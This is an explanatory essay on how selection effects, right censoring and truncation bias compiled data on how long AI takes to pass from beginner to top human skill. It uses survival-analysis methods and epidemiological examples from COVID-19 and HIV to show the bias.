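# Selection effects and censoring in data on how long AI takes to cross the human range

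## Crossing times and the lists that record them

Computer programs have overtaken the best human players of chess, draughts and Go, and they match or beat trained people at tasks such as sorting photographs and reading retinal scans. Usually, the best programs were for some years better than human beginners but worse than human champions. This period lasted about half a century in chess and about three years in one kind of image classification. People who study the pace of AI progress have compiled lists of such figures and use them to argue about how fast AI will move from ordinary to outstanding human ability in other fields.

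The lists are short and are not random samples. Most entries are fields where AI has already reached the top of the human range, because a field where it is still partway through has no final crossing time to report. Compilers also tend to choose fields that are famous or have good records. Statisticians call such distortions selection effects, and they use the term censoring for cases where observation ends before the outcome occurs. Medical researchers face both problems when they study how long patients live after a diagnosis, and their methods, known as survival analysis, partly apply to AI.

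### The terms, with chess as the example

A *domain* is a task with a measure of skill that can be used to compare AI and humans. Chess is convenient because players have Elo ratings, which are computed from who beats whom. The *human range* is the span of skill from a human beginner to the best human in the domain. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, puts this range at roughly 800 to 2882, where 2882 is Magnus Carlsen's rating in May 2014.

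The *crossing time* is the number of years between the *entry date*, when AI reaches the bottom of the human range, and the date when it passes the chosen top of the range. For chess, AI Impacts sets the entry date at 1957 "at the latest". In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, while the best human, Garry Kasparov, stood at 2851. The crossing time for chess is therefore about 49 years.

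Both dates are uncertain. The 1957 date comes from an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 Elo in about 1950. AI Impacts preferred Moravec's graph, partly because it considered him the more reliable author and partly to err towards a narrow human range. Many readers would expect the end date to be 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match, though winning one match does not show that Deep Blue would have had the higher rating. Depending on the dates chosen, the crossing lasted between 40 years (1957 to 1997) and 56 years (1950 to 2006).

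A crossing time covers the whole history of AI in a domain, not the training of one program. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, passed the human range within hours. The discussion post *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* rightly excludes such cases, because the first programs to play at a weak human level had appeared decades earlier.

The compiler also sets a *closing date*, after which the compilation records no more crossings. A list of finished crossings drawn up in 2000, with the same rule about ratings, would not have included chess.

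### The AI Impacts compilation

In October 2020 AI Impacts (2020) published articles on five domains: chess, Go, English draughts (checkers), the video game StarCraft, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A 2018 article in the same series covers diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from images of the retina. The compilation is now historical, since its latest crossing ended in 2018, before general-purpose language models began to exceed expert scores on examinations. The table gives AI Impacts' own wording for each crossing time.

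| Domain | Crossing time as AI Impacts words it | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | "~49 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman level" | 1957 at the latest | 2006, Rybka's rating |
| Go | ">30 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman level" | Before 1987 | 2017, AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player |
| English draughts | "over 30 years to go from beginner level to superhuman level" | About 1956, before 1961 | 1994, Chinook draws six games with the world champion |
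| StarCraft | "~21 years to pass from beginner level to high professional human level" | 1998 | 2018, AlphaStar beats a strong professional |
| ImageNet | "3 years to pass from untrained human level to trained human level" | 2012, 15.3% error | 2015, 4.5% error |
| Diabetic retinopathy | "around ten years to reach expert human level performance" | 1996, just below expert level | 2016, level with eight ophthalmologists |

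The starting dates are the weakest part of the data. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied on informed guesses about early programs, including one set from someone who had written a successful Go program, and could establish only that AI had passed beginners by 1987. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, took the date from private conversations with people who write tournament bots. Arthur Samuel demonstrated a draughts program on television in 1956. AI Impacts, in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), infers that the program played at beginner level or better from a report that IBM's share price rose fifteen points when shareholders saw it. AI Impacts calls that inference weak and the draughts data "somewhat unreliable".

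The tops of the ranges also differ. AlphaStar's opponent, MaNa, had finished about thirteenth in that year's championship circuit, so the top of the StarCraft range is well below the best human, although Korzekwa labels the row "superhuman" in the summary table. For ImageNet, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the bottom of the range by having five staff and friends classify images; their median accuracy was 81%. The top is the 5.1% error rate of the better of two trained annotators. Hardly anyone practises classifying ImageNet pictures, and nobody knows how accurate a gifted person could become after years of training.

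Retinopathy is the least like a crossing. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) compares programs with the average ophthalmologist, who caught 82% of diseased cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy ones. The first known program, in 1996, scored 88.4% and 83.5% on these measures. Google's, in 2016, scored 97.5% and 93.4%, still slightly below the doctors on the second. These dates are twenty years apart, yet Johnson gives the time as "around ten years" without explaining the difference. Either figure covers only the last stretch below expert level and omits the years from beginner upward. That leaves the three board games as the only entries that run from a beginner to roughly the best human.

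The index to the series, AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* (2022), is an unfinished stub that gives no rule for choosing domains, and it omits the ImageNet article, which has the shortest crossing time of all. An older AI Impacts overview, *The range of human intelligence*, introduces its examples as "five relevant cases that we know of": chess, Go, checkers, the television quiz Jeopardy, and the handling of physical objects by robots. It acknowledges that most of them are board games and that these are the ones its researchers know best. It also lists poker, arithmetic and constraint satisfaction as areas they had not studied enough to include. The cases are therefore a convenience sample, which in practice favours well-known contests with published results.

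Such figures are used in a dispute about how AI will progress near the human level. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the distance from an average person to Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from a mouse to a person, so AI might pass through the human range almost at once. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, responded to this view by noting that game programs had taken decades to cross the range. She argued that more general AI would probably take some time too, but allowed that board games could all be exceptions. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, found a shorter interval of one to two years in a recent set of cases, though they count from "well below expert" rather than from beginner, and their estimate applies only "where crossings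 happen".

### Ellis's project

AI Impacts also suggested that others research how long AI took to go from the worst performance to average human skill, and from there to superhuman skill, for skills "where machines have surpassed humans". This wording limited the question to finished crossings. Asher Ellis's *AI Performance on Human Tasks* took up the question for five tasks: poker, image classification, text summarisation, visual art and manual dexterity.

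For mostly practical reasons, Ellis turned to describing where humans and machines are each stronger and what errors each makes, and kept the dates as a sideline. Developers had tested some programs only against experts, so there was no way to tell when those programs had passed beginners or average people. Poker was the clearest case. On other tasks, humans and machines differed in kind, and a single scale of skill did not fit them.

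In Limit Hold 'Em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, Ellis counts 18 years from a program that played "better than average" in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015. For text summarisation, the record starts with beginner level in 2005 and ends with average human level in 2019. For dexterity, the date of reaching beginner level is listed as "Unknown".

Both compilations include image classification and use the same 5.1% human error rate, but they define the human range differently. AI Impacts treats 5.1% as the top of the range and ends the crossing in 2015. Ellis treats it as average human performance, sets superhuman performance at half that error rate, and ends the crossing in 2017. AI Impacts' beginners have an error rate of about 19%, which AI passes in 2012, while Ellis's beginner has about twice the 5.1% rate, which AI reaches in 2013. The resulting crossing times of three years for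 AI Impacts and four for Ellis are similar, but they cover different spans of skill.

### Which domains are missing

On any given date, every task on which one could compare humans and AI is in one of five states. A task is *crossed* if the best AI result has passed the top of the human range, and *in progress* if the best result is still improving but has not passed the top. It is *stalled* if work continues but the best result has stopped improving inside the human range, and *abandoned* if work or measurement stopped before the crossing was complete. Many tasks are *never attempted*.

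| State | AI Impacts' crossing-time articles | *The range of human intelligence* | Ellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | All six, three of them only to a lower top | Chess, checkers, Jeopardy | Poker, image classification, visual art (with human help) |
| In progress | None | Go, physical manipulation | Text summarisation, dexterity |
| Stalled | None | None | None |
| Abandoned | None | None | None |
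| Never attempted | None | None | None |

Go appears in two rows because the overview predates AlphaGo's victories; Grace noted at the time that Go programs were getting close to superhuman play but had not reached it. Classifying the middle rows takes some judgement. AI Impacts placed robots in the fumbling, slow part of the human range on some manipulation tasks and thought nobody expected normal human ability soon, which is close to calling the domain stalled. Ellis put dexterity below the human range altogether, except on specific tasks. On that reading, AI has not yet entered the range, so the domain does not have even an unfinished crossing time. The label can also change with the date and the observer. In January 2015 Grace described automatic driving as moving gradually through the human range, but in August 2017 Slate Star Codex said it seemed to have been stuck for a while between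 the worst human drivers and the best.

Abandoned domains are harder to notice because no new results appear in them. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) contains an example. It presents a statistical model that places AI systems and groups of people on four common scales of skill. One scale rests on older question-answering tests, and humans' apparent lead on it is an artefact of testing having stopped. Nobody had run the eight tests that best define the scale on any AI model newer than mid-2024, and most scores were already near 0.9 out of 1 by then.

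A commenter on the Slate Star Codex essay observed that nobody stages contests between humans and computers in compiling spreadsheets or in political glad-handing. Such comparisons happen where both sides have some chance of winning. If that is right, people tend to start measuring skill in a domain, and so can record a crossing time, at about the time AI becomes good enough to be interesting in it.

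### An average needs a population

The six crossing times from AI Impacts average about 25 years, if Go's "over 30" is taken as 30, draughts as 38 and retinopathy as ten. The four games average 34.5 years and the two image tasks 6.5, so the overall mean mostly reflects how many of each AI Impacts happened to write up. Counting the games as a single domain with a crossing time of 34.5 years lowers the mean to about 16, even though the underlying times are the same.

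An average crossing time depends on which domains are counted, and nobody has defined the population of domains. Poker could be one domain or several. By Ellis's account, programs mastered the fixed-bet game in 2015, the two-player no-limit game in 2017 and the six-player no-limit game in 2019. A plain list counts chess and reading retinal scans equally, but one could instead weight domains by the number of people who do the work or by its economic value. One could also restrict the population to domains that AI has entered, since no others can have a crossing time. That definition is coherent, but the resulting average would not describe human skills in general.

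Compilers of newer data face the same choice. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* combined many tests into one scale of technical and scientific skill, and so recorded a single crossing, still in progress. On that scale AI passed the average human in December 2022 and the domain expert in May 2025, and was on trend to pass the top human performers in about October 2027. The Lab's later model uses four scales. It places AI above every human group in scientific knowledge, but only drawing level with skilled generalists on long multi-step tasks in late summer 2026, and still behind human experts on abstract puzzles. The results changed partly because the AI models were newer and partly because the domains were redrawn. The earlier analysis had also dropped eight of 38 tests because they were easy for people and hard for AI, and so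 did not fit a single scale. Dropping them was reasonable for that purpose, but the eight included some of the abstract puzzles on which people have stayed ahead of AI longest.

### Survival, hazard and two ways of losing cases

Suppose the population is settled and contains 1,000 domains, all of which AI entered on the same day. AI crosses 100 of them in the first year, 90 in the second and 81 in the third. The *survival function* S(t) is the share of domains not yet crossed t years after entry. Here S(1) is 0.9, S(2) is 0.81 and S(3) is 0.729.

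The *hazard* is the chance that a domain not yet crossed will be crossed in a given year. If 100 of 1,000 domains are crossed in the first year, 90 of the remaining 900 in the second and 81 of the remaining 810 in the third, the hazard is 10% each year. The yearly count of crossings falls only because fewer domains are left. The survival function is the product of the yearly chances of staying uncrossed, so after three years it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. At a steady 10%, half the domains are crossed by the seventh year and about 12% remain after twenty. Real hazards can change over time. If the easy domains are crossed first, the hazard among the rest drops and the survival curve flattens. In a stalled domain, the hazard is close to zero for as long as the stall lasts.

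Suppose a compiler stops collecting data at the end of the third year, when 271 of the 1,000 domains have been crossed and 729 have not. The compiler could list all 1,000 and mark the 729 as "more than three years". This is *right censoring*, in which an unfinished domain is in the data but its crossing time is known only to exceed some value. Listing only the finished crossings is *right truncation*, in which a domain enters the data only if its crossing finished by the closing date. The censored list shows that 72.9% of domains remained uncrossed after three years. That share can't be calculated from the truncated list, which contains 271 crossing times of three years or less and no record of how many domains, if any, are missing.

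Two variants matter for AI. *Left truncation* excludes domains that AI had already crossed when observation began, so a project that started tracking uncrossed domains in 2020 would never include chess. *Informative censoring* occurs when observation stops for reasons related to how long the crossing would have taken. Developers may drop a test because progress has stalled, or because scores are so high that the test is no longer interesting, and these two reasons bias the record in opposite directions.

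The AI Impacts crossing times are much closer to the second compiler's file than to the first, and their "more than" signs can mislead readers about which crossings are unfinished. Go's ">30 years" reflects uncertainty about when the crossing began; AI completed it in 2017. StarCraft's 21 years has no such sign, but it is a minimum if the top of the range is the best human player, because AlphaStar's win over MaNa did not complete that crossing.

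## Why a list of finished crossings makes them look short and getting shorter

A list of only finished crossings leaves out those still under way at the closing date, which tend to be slower. This makes the average crossing time on the list too low. The bias is stronger for domains that AI entered recently, because slow crossings there have had less time to finish. As a result, crossings can appear to be speeding up even if they take as long as they always did.

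### Long crossings and late starts

Suppose AI enters a domain in year x and takes T years to cross it, and the compiler closes the list in year c. The domain appears on the list only if x + T ≤ c, so T can be no longer than the time available, L = c − x. If the list closes in 2026, L is 60 years for a domain that AI entered in 1966 but only ten years for one it entered in 2016. The list therefore includes an eleven-year crossing that began in 1966 but not one that began in 2016.

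To put numbers on this, assume that crossing times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of m = 30 years in every era. This is the distribution that a constant hazard produces, here 1/30 or about 3.3% a year. The share of domains crossed within L years is 1 − e^(−L/m), and the mean of the recorded crossing times is

R = m − L / (e^(L/m) − 1).

The formula comes from splitting the domains into finished and unfinished ones. Of the domains that AI entered in 1996, it has crossed 63.2% by 2026. Because the hazard is constant, the other 36.8% need another 30 years on average, so their crossing times will average 60 years. The mean for all the domains is 30 years, so 0.632 × R + 0.368 × 60 = 30, and R, the mean for the finished ones, is 12.5 years.

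| Entry year | Years available by 2026 | Share of domains on the list | Mean recorded crossing time | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 60 | 86% | 20.6 years | 30 years |
| 1996 | 30 | 63% | 12.5 years | 30 years |
| 2016 | 10 | 28% | 4.7 years | 30 years |

The recorded mean falls by more than three quarters from the first row to the last, although AI is no faster in 2016 than in 1966. If someone updated the list in 2046, the domains from 2016 would have had 30 years to finish crossing, and their recorded mean would have risen to 12.5 years.

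For crossings that began recently, the mean recorded time is close to half the time available, almost regardless of the true mean. With ten years available, it is 4.7 years if crossings take 30 years on average and 5.0 if they take 300. A tenfold drop in the speed of AI therefore barely changes the recorded times, but it reduces the share of domains on the list from 28% to about 3%.

The size of the bias depends on the assumed distribution of crossing times. If every crossing took exactly 30 years, the recorded mean would be correct for domains entered up to 1996, and no later domain would be on the list. The bias arises because crossing times vary and the closing date cuts off the long ones. Under any distribution, this cutoff can only lower the recorded mean for a given entry year.

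The apparent trend also depends on whether one sorts the list by entry date or finishing date. Suppose AI has entered the same number of domains every year since 1956, and none before. A crossing finished in 1966 cannot have taken more than ten years, which keeps the average for that year down to 4.7 years. The average rises to 12.5 years for crossings finished in 1986 and 20.6 years for those finished in 2016. The crossings therefore seem to slow down when sorted by finishing date, even though the same crossings seem to speed up when sorted by entry date.

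Some crossing times in the AI Impacts compilation are very near the limit. Most of its articles date from October 2020, so StarCraft, where AI entered the human range in 1998, could appear only with a crossing time of 22 years or less. In order of entry date, the recorded times are 38 years out of a possible 64 for draughts, 49 out of 63 for chess, 30 out of 33 for Go (if AI entered the range in 1987), about 21 out of 22 for StarCraft, and 3 out of 8 for ImageNet. Because the limit is lower for later entries, we would expect some decline in the recorded times even if AI were not crossing the range any faster.

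### More starts every year

The table above treats each entry year separately. An average over the whole list also depends on how many domains AI entered each year, because the domains it entered most recently have the shortest recorded times. If AI had entered the same number of domains every year from 1966 to 2026, and the true mean crossing time were 30 years, the mean on the list would be 14.3 years. If the number of entries had grown by 5% a year, it would be 10.5 years.

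Hisano and Sornette (2012) derived the general formula in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, for the time between the statement of a conjecture and its proof. To apply it to AI, suppose that the number of new entries in year x is proportional to e^(ax), and that crossing times have the same density f(t) in every era. Among the crossings that AI finishes in a given year, those that took t years began t years earlier, when the number of new entries was e^(−at) times that of the finishing year. The recorded times therefore follow f(t) × e^(−at), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This holds for every finishing year, and so for the whole list, provided that the record is long compared with the crossing times.

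Epidemiologists use the same formula for the delay between infection and symptoms, for example in *Detecting changes in generation and serial intervals under varying pathogen biology*. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* explains why. While an epidemic grows, recently infected people far outnumber those infected long ago, so delays measured backward from when symptoms appear include too many short ones.

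If crossing times are exponential, multiplying by e^(−at) adds the growth rate a to the hazard. For illustration, if the true mean were 30 years and growth were 5% a year, the hazard would become 1/30 + 1/20 = 1/12, so the recorded mean over a long record would be 12 years. At 2% a year, roughly the rate at which Hisano and Sornette found new conjectures appearing, it would be about 19 years.

If starts grow 5% a year and crossing times are exponentially distributed, the recorded mean stays below 20 years however slow the crossings are. Hisano and Sornette found more generally that when starts grow at rate a, the frequency of very long recorded times t must fall at least as fast as e^(−at). A list of finished crossings can therefore make long crossings look rare when they are common but mostly unfinished.

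The bias is worse when domains differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the domains AI enters are easy, with a mean crossing time of ten years, and half are hard, with a mean of 100. With 5% growth, AI has finished two thirds of the easy ones and one sixth of the hard ones by the closing date. Easy domains then make up four fifths of the list. The easy crossings average 6.7 years and the hard ones 16.7, so the recorded mean is 8.7 years, while the true mean is 55.

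Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) call this effect of growth "dynamical bias" in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, and point out that it reverses when the number of starts declines. If AI entered 1% fewer domains each year, the crossings it finished in a recent year would average about 43 years instead of 30, because many of them would have begun when AI was entering more domains. The direction of this part of the bias therefore depends on whether the number of domains AI enters each year is growing. It probably is, because researchers keep inventing new tests, though a new test doesn't always mean a new domain.

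### Early COVID-19 data

Epidemiologists have been able to see how far off their early figures for an epidemic were, because the missing cases turn up within weeks or months. It may take decades to find out how long the missing AI crossings last.

Overton, Stage and colleagues (2020), in *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, estimated the incubation period of COVID-19, the time from infection to first symptoms. Their data ended on 20 January 2020 and covered 65 people who had caught the virus in Wuhan and then travelled elsewhere. Someone infected on 18 January could be included only if they fell ill within two days. The estimated mean incubation period was 3.49 days without a correction for this and 4.69 days with it, so the uncorrected figure was about a quarter too low.

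The error mattered more in practice for the longest incubation periods, which affect quarantine. Without the correction, 99% of the people who would develop symptoms appeared to do so within ten days, rather than the corrected 14. Overton and colleagues also applied the same method to 162 cases with data up to 9 February, and to 52 people who had caught the virus outside Wuhan from a known source. The mean incubation period was 4.84 days in both groups. The agreement is reassuring, although all three corrected figures rely on the same kind of model.

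The growth formula predicts an error of about this size. Overton and colleagues put the growth of infections in Wuhan at 25% a day and described incubation periods by a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right side. Multiplying their corrected distribution by e^(−0.25t) lowers its mean from 4.69 days to 3.3. This rough calculation ignores details of how people got into the data, but its result is close to the 3.49 days they found without the correction.

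The bias can be much larger when the delays are long compared with the time available. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) covers 304 people in the UK who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. On average, they had died 7.1 days after their first symptoms, and most had fallen ill less than 20 days before the cut-off. Allowing for truncation with a gamma distribution raised the estimated average to between 19 and 36 days, depending on the method.

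These data also contained a false speed-up. People who fell ill on 20 March were in the sample only if they died within about 16 days, and people who fell ill on 31 March only if they died within about five. As Seaman and colleagues note, the later group would therefore show a shorter average time to death even if the course of the disease had not changed.

In both of these cases the "true" figure is an estimate, but *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* (Vekaria, Overton and colleagues, 2021) compared early figures with nearly complete records. The early figures came from data on hospital stays in England from May 2020, when many patients were still in hospital. The later data, from January 2021, covered the same period of admissions. For patients who had spent time in intensive care, the early data understated the average stay by more than five days. The longest stay that could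 have appeared in the early data was 62 days, and the longest in the later data was 245.

Truncation may not explain the full five days. Between the two dates, hospitals also corrected errors and added missing patients, so the number of patients in the analysis rose from 6,208 to 13,800. Vekaria and colleagues had tried to correct for the unfinished stays in advance, but their best correction made up only about a quarter of the shortfall.

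These examples are relevant to AI even when whoever compiles the list knows that AI has not finished crossing the human range in some domains. Charniga and colleagues point out that dropping unfinished cases from an analysis has the same effect as never having had them.

### "Where crossings happen"

Margondai and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that crossings take one to two years "where crossings happen". One of their examples is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When it was published in late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best AI model 39%, and the leading models passed the experts within roughly a year. Another example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, where Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points in 2024, with human help in translating the problems into formal language, and 35 in 2025 without that help.

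The crossings in the paper took place between 2023 and 2026. AI had about 2.6 years to cross a test released at the end of 2023 before the paper appeared. Suppose AI takes 30 years on average to go from the first published score to expert level, with a constant hazard. The tests crossed before the paper appeared would then have taken an average of 1.3 years. If the true average were two years, the recorded average would be 1.0. A window of this length would therefore produce intervals of about one to two years under either assumption, so these intervals are weak evidence of how long crossings take in general.

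The two assumptions do differ in how many tests AI would have crossed. With a mean of two years, it would have crossed 73% of the tests from the end of 2023 by July 2026, compared with only 8% with a mean of 30 years. Margondai and colleagues report crossings in several fields, including science and competition mathematics, which makes the slowest assumptions less plausible. But AI researchers publish so many tests that a dozen crossings could be a large or small share of them.

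The paper also describes tasks on which humans were still ahead. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, AI systems scored under 5% when it came out in 2025, and the best commercial systems were still far below human level at the end of that year. The best agents completed about 30% of the tasks in a simulated software company, and robots completed 12% of real household tasks. A chart in the paper shows two crossings and four human leads, but these counts don't give a usable success rate because the authors picked the six cases to illustrate how uneven AI progress is, and the cases started at different times. One of the four leads was already out of date because it used scores from the 2023 release of GAIA, a test of questions that people find simple, and AI systems had improved a great deal on it since.

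The statement by Margondai and colleagues describes finished crossings fairly, and they attach the right condition to it. It would be a mistake to drop that condition and expect robots to do housework as well as people within two years of reaching some starting score. Among the limitations, they discuss inflated test scores and how quickly findings go out of date, but they do not mention that the estimate leaves out unfinished crossings.

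### The TIME chart

*4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023), published in TIME in August, used a chart to make the stronger claim that AI was surpassing humans at new tasks at an increasing rate. The chart's data came from *Plotting Progress in AI*, a post by Contextual AI, which builds AI systems for businesses.

Each line on the chart shows AI scores on one benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems. The line starts with the best AI score in the paper that introduced the benchmark and rises towards human performance. The rise does not measure a crossing time in the sense used here, because the starting score may be well below or well above that of a human beginner. Contextual AI also scaled the scores so that every line starts at the same distance from the human level. A benchmark on which AI began 10 points behind people starts at the same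 height as one on which it began 60 points behind, so a steep line may only mean that AI started close to the human level.

Voronoi's *AI vs. Humans*, a later table based on the same data, covers eight skills and gives the year AI matched humans at six of them. Those years are 2015 for image recognition, 2017 for speech recognition, 2018 for handwriting recognition and reading comprehension, 2020 for language understanding and 2023 for common-sense sentence completion. The table gives no year for school mathematics or code generation. AI had therefore matched humans at five of the skills before 2023, the year of the TIME chart, and at a sixth during that year, but had not yet matched them at the other two.

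The chart is therefore better than a list of finished crossings, since it includes lines for two skills that had not reached the human level. Those skills are right-censored. A reader who compares only the lines that reached the human level truncates the data.

If "rate" means the number of skills crossed per year, the table does not support the claim that the rate was increasing. Four of the six crossings fall between 2015 and 2018, and two between 2019 and 2023. Even a rising number would be weak evidence of faster AI, because if people publish more benchmarks each year, AI will eventually cross more of them each year even if each crossing takes just as long.

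The chart is more informative if "rate" means the steepness of the lines. The handwriting benchmark MNIST dates from 1998, and AI took 20 years to match humans on it. AI matched humans on GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018, in less than a year according to Contextual AI, or in about two years based on the date in Voronoi's table.

Truncation could explain part of this difference. By 2023, AI had had 25 years to cross a benchmark from 1998 but only five to cross one from 2018. If the true mean were ten years for both, the finished crossings would average 7.8 years for the older group and 2.3 for the newer. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* presents twelve benchmarks from the same source. Voronoi's table omits some of these, including SuperGLUE, which AI crossed even faster than GLUE,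 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks on which AI was still behind humans.

After AI quickly passed GLUE and SuperGLUE, researchers deliberately built harder benchmarks, and Contextual AI describes the curves for these as slightly less steep. It still considers the time from a benchmark's introduction to its solution significantly different from what it was before the recent advances in AI.

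### Telling a real speed-up from a false one

A real speed-up would also make late crossings shorter than early ones, so the average should fall whether or not AI is getting faster. Comparing the earlier example with a second one shows how alike the two cases can be. In the second, the list again closes in 2026, but the true mean falls from 30 years for domains entered in 1966 to 15 for those entered in 1996 and 7.5 for those entered in 2016.

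| Entry year | Recorded mean, no speed-up | Recorded mean, real speed-up | Crossed within ten years, no speed-up | Crossed within ten years, real speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 20.6 years | 20.6 years | 28% | 28% |
| 1996 | 12.5 years | 10.3 years | 28% | 49% |
| 2016 | 4.7 years | 3.9 years | 28% | 74% |

The recorded means in the two cases differ by at most 2.2 years, even though AI has become four times as fast in one and no faster in the other. With only a handful of domains in each row, that difference is too small to distinguish the cases. The share of domains crossed within ten years of entry stays at 28% if AI has not sped up and rises to 74% if it has. This share is comparable across entry years because each is given the same ten years.

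The ten-year limit is a choice. A shorter limit would include more recent domains but provide no information about slower crossings. Whatever the limit, domains can be included only once that many years have passed since AI entered them. The ten-year share for domains that AI entered in 2016 became available in 2026, and the share for those it entered in 2020 will be available in 2030.

The finished crossings also offer weak evidence of a real speed-up. Truncation, which removes long crossings from recent years, leaves short early crossings on the list. If AI had always been as fast as it is now, a list reaching back to the 1950s should therefore include some domains that AI entered then and crossed within a few years. The AI Impacts compilation has none, but only two of its entries, chess and draughts, go back that far. If the true mean crossing time had been 30 years all along, the chance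 that both would take more than 20 years, given that AI had crossed them by 2020, is about one in five. A compiler might also have overlooked an early domain that AI crossed quickly and without much notice.

The benchmarks behind the TIME chart allow a slightly better comparison. AI did not match humans within five years on either of the two benchmarks from the 1990s, which tested handwriting and speech recognition. It did so on all three benchmarks published between 2016 and 2019: the reading test SQuAD (2016), GLUE (2018) and the sentence-completion test HellaSwag (2019). The mathematics and programming tests date from 2021 and were only about two years old in 2023, so they have to be left out. The difference between the older and newer benchmarks points towards a real speed-up. Truncation cannot explain it, since all five had reached or nearly reached the five-year limit by 2023.

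The weakness of this comparison is its choice of five benchmarks, which are among the best known of their time. Researchers published many others in the same years. A proper calculation of the share would need to include every benchmark from each period, even those that AI never crossed.

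## Estimating crossing times from finished cases alone

Estimating the share of domains crossed within ten years requires data on every domain AI entered, including those it has not crossed. Often only the finished crossings are known. Their entry dates can still be used to correct part of the bias, because each date shows the longest a crossing could have taken and still made the list. Statisticians developed methods for this in the 1980s to estimate how long people infected with HIV take to develop AIDS.

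### The transfusion cases

Most AIDS patients could not say when they had caught the virus, but for patients infected by a blood transfusion, the date of the transfusion was the date of infection. Nobody knew how many people transfusions had infected, however, as Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988) explain in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS*. Researchers learned of an infected person only if that person developed AIDS before data collection ended. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1989), in *Inference Based on Retrospective Ascertainment*, analysed records of such patients from the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta.

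These records have the same form as a list of finished crossings. Infection corresponds to AI entering a domain, and an AIDS diagnosis corresponds to AI completing the crossing. Infected people who were still well correspond to the unfinished domains, and their number was also unknown.

### Allowing for the years available

Statisticians usually fit data by choosing the distribution that makes the data most probable. They call the probability of the data under a given distribution its likelihood. Let f(t) be the probability that a crossing takes t years, and F(t) the share of domains that AI crosses within t years, which is one minus the survival function. If AI entered a domain in year x and crossed it in t years, and the list closes in year c, the domain contributes this ratio to the likelihood:

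f(t) / F(c − x)

The numerator is the probability of the recorded crossing time. The denominator is the probability that AI finishes the crossing within the c − x years available, which is the condition for being on the list. The ratio is therefore the probability of the recorded time, given that the domain is on the list. Multiplying the ratios for all the domains gives the *conditional likelihood*, one of several that Seaman and colleagues compare in their review.

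Dividing by F changes how informative each domain is. For example, suppose AI entered a domain in 2016 and crossed the human range in five years, and the list closes in 2026. If crossing times are exponential with a mean of ten years, the density divided by F is 0.061 / 0.632, or 0.096. If the mean is 30 years, it is 0.028 / 0.283, or 0.100. The densities alone favour the ten-year mean by more than two to one, but the ratios are almost equal, so this crossing provides almost no evidence about whether AI is fast or slow.

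A domain that AI entered in 1966 and crossed in 40 years is much more informative. Its ratio is 0.0018 if the mean crossing time is ten years and 0.0102 if it is 30, so it favours the longer mean by more than five to one. Most of the information about long crossings comes from such old domains.

The method assumes that crossing times have the same distribution in every era. This is a large assumption for AI, since many people consult these lists to find out whether crossings are getting faster. If they are, the method will treat recent short crossings as unusually fast cases from a slower population and overestimate crossing times for recent domains.

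### Modelling the start dates as well

The conditional likelihood takes the entry dates as given. A *joint likelihood* also uses the number of domains that AI entered at each date. If g(x) is the share of domains that AI entered in year x, each domain contributes g(x) × f(t), divided by the chance that a domain with an unknown entry date finishes by date c. That chance is the average of F(c − x) over all entry dates, weighted by g(x).

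An example from Seaman and colleagues, with domains in place of patients, shows what the entry dates add. Suppose AI enters each domain in year 0 or year 1 and crosses it either at once or after one year, and the list closes in year 1. The list has ten domains that AI entered in year 0 and crossed at once, ten that it entered in year 0 and crossed a year later, and none that it entered in year 1. The conditional likelihood gives an estimate of one half for the share of immediate crossings. Now suppose the compiler also knows that AI enters equal numbers of domains in the two years. Then AI probably entered many domains in year 1, and it crossed none of them at once, because any it had would be on the list. The joint likelihood uses this information and lowers the estimate to one third.

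The gain in precision can be substantial. Seaman and colleagues calculated how well each likelihood estimates a mean delay when new cases grow exponentially. When the growth rate had to be estimated from the same data, the conditional likelihood was between 67% and almost 100% as efficient as the joint one. At 67%, ignoring the start dates loses as much precision as discarding a third of the sample.

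This extra precision comes entirely from what the analyst assumes about the start dates. Seaman and colleagues cite a proof by Kalbfleisch and Lawless that the joint and conditional likelihoods give identical estimates if the analyst lets the start dates follow any pattern. A wrong assumption can make the estimate badly wrong. For the British COVID-19 deaths, the joint likelihood gave a mean of 19 days when the growth rate was estimated from the data (11% a day) and 36 days when it was taken from earlier work (14% a day).

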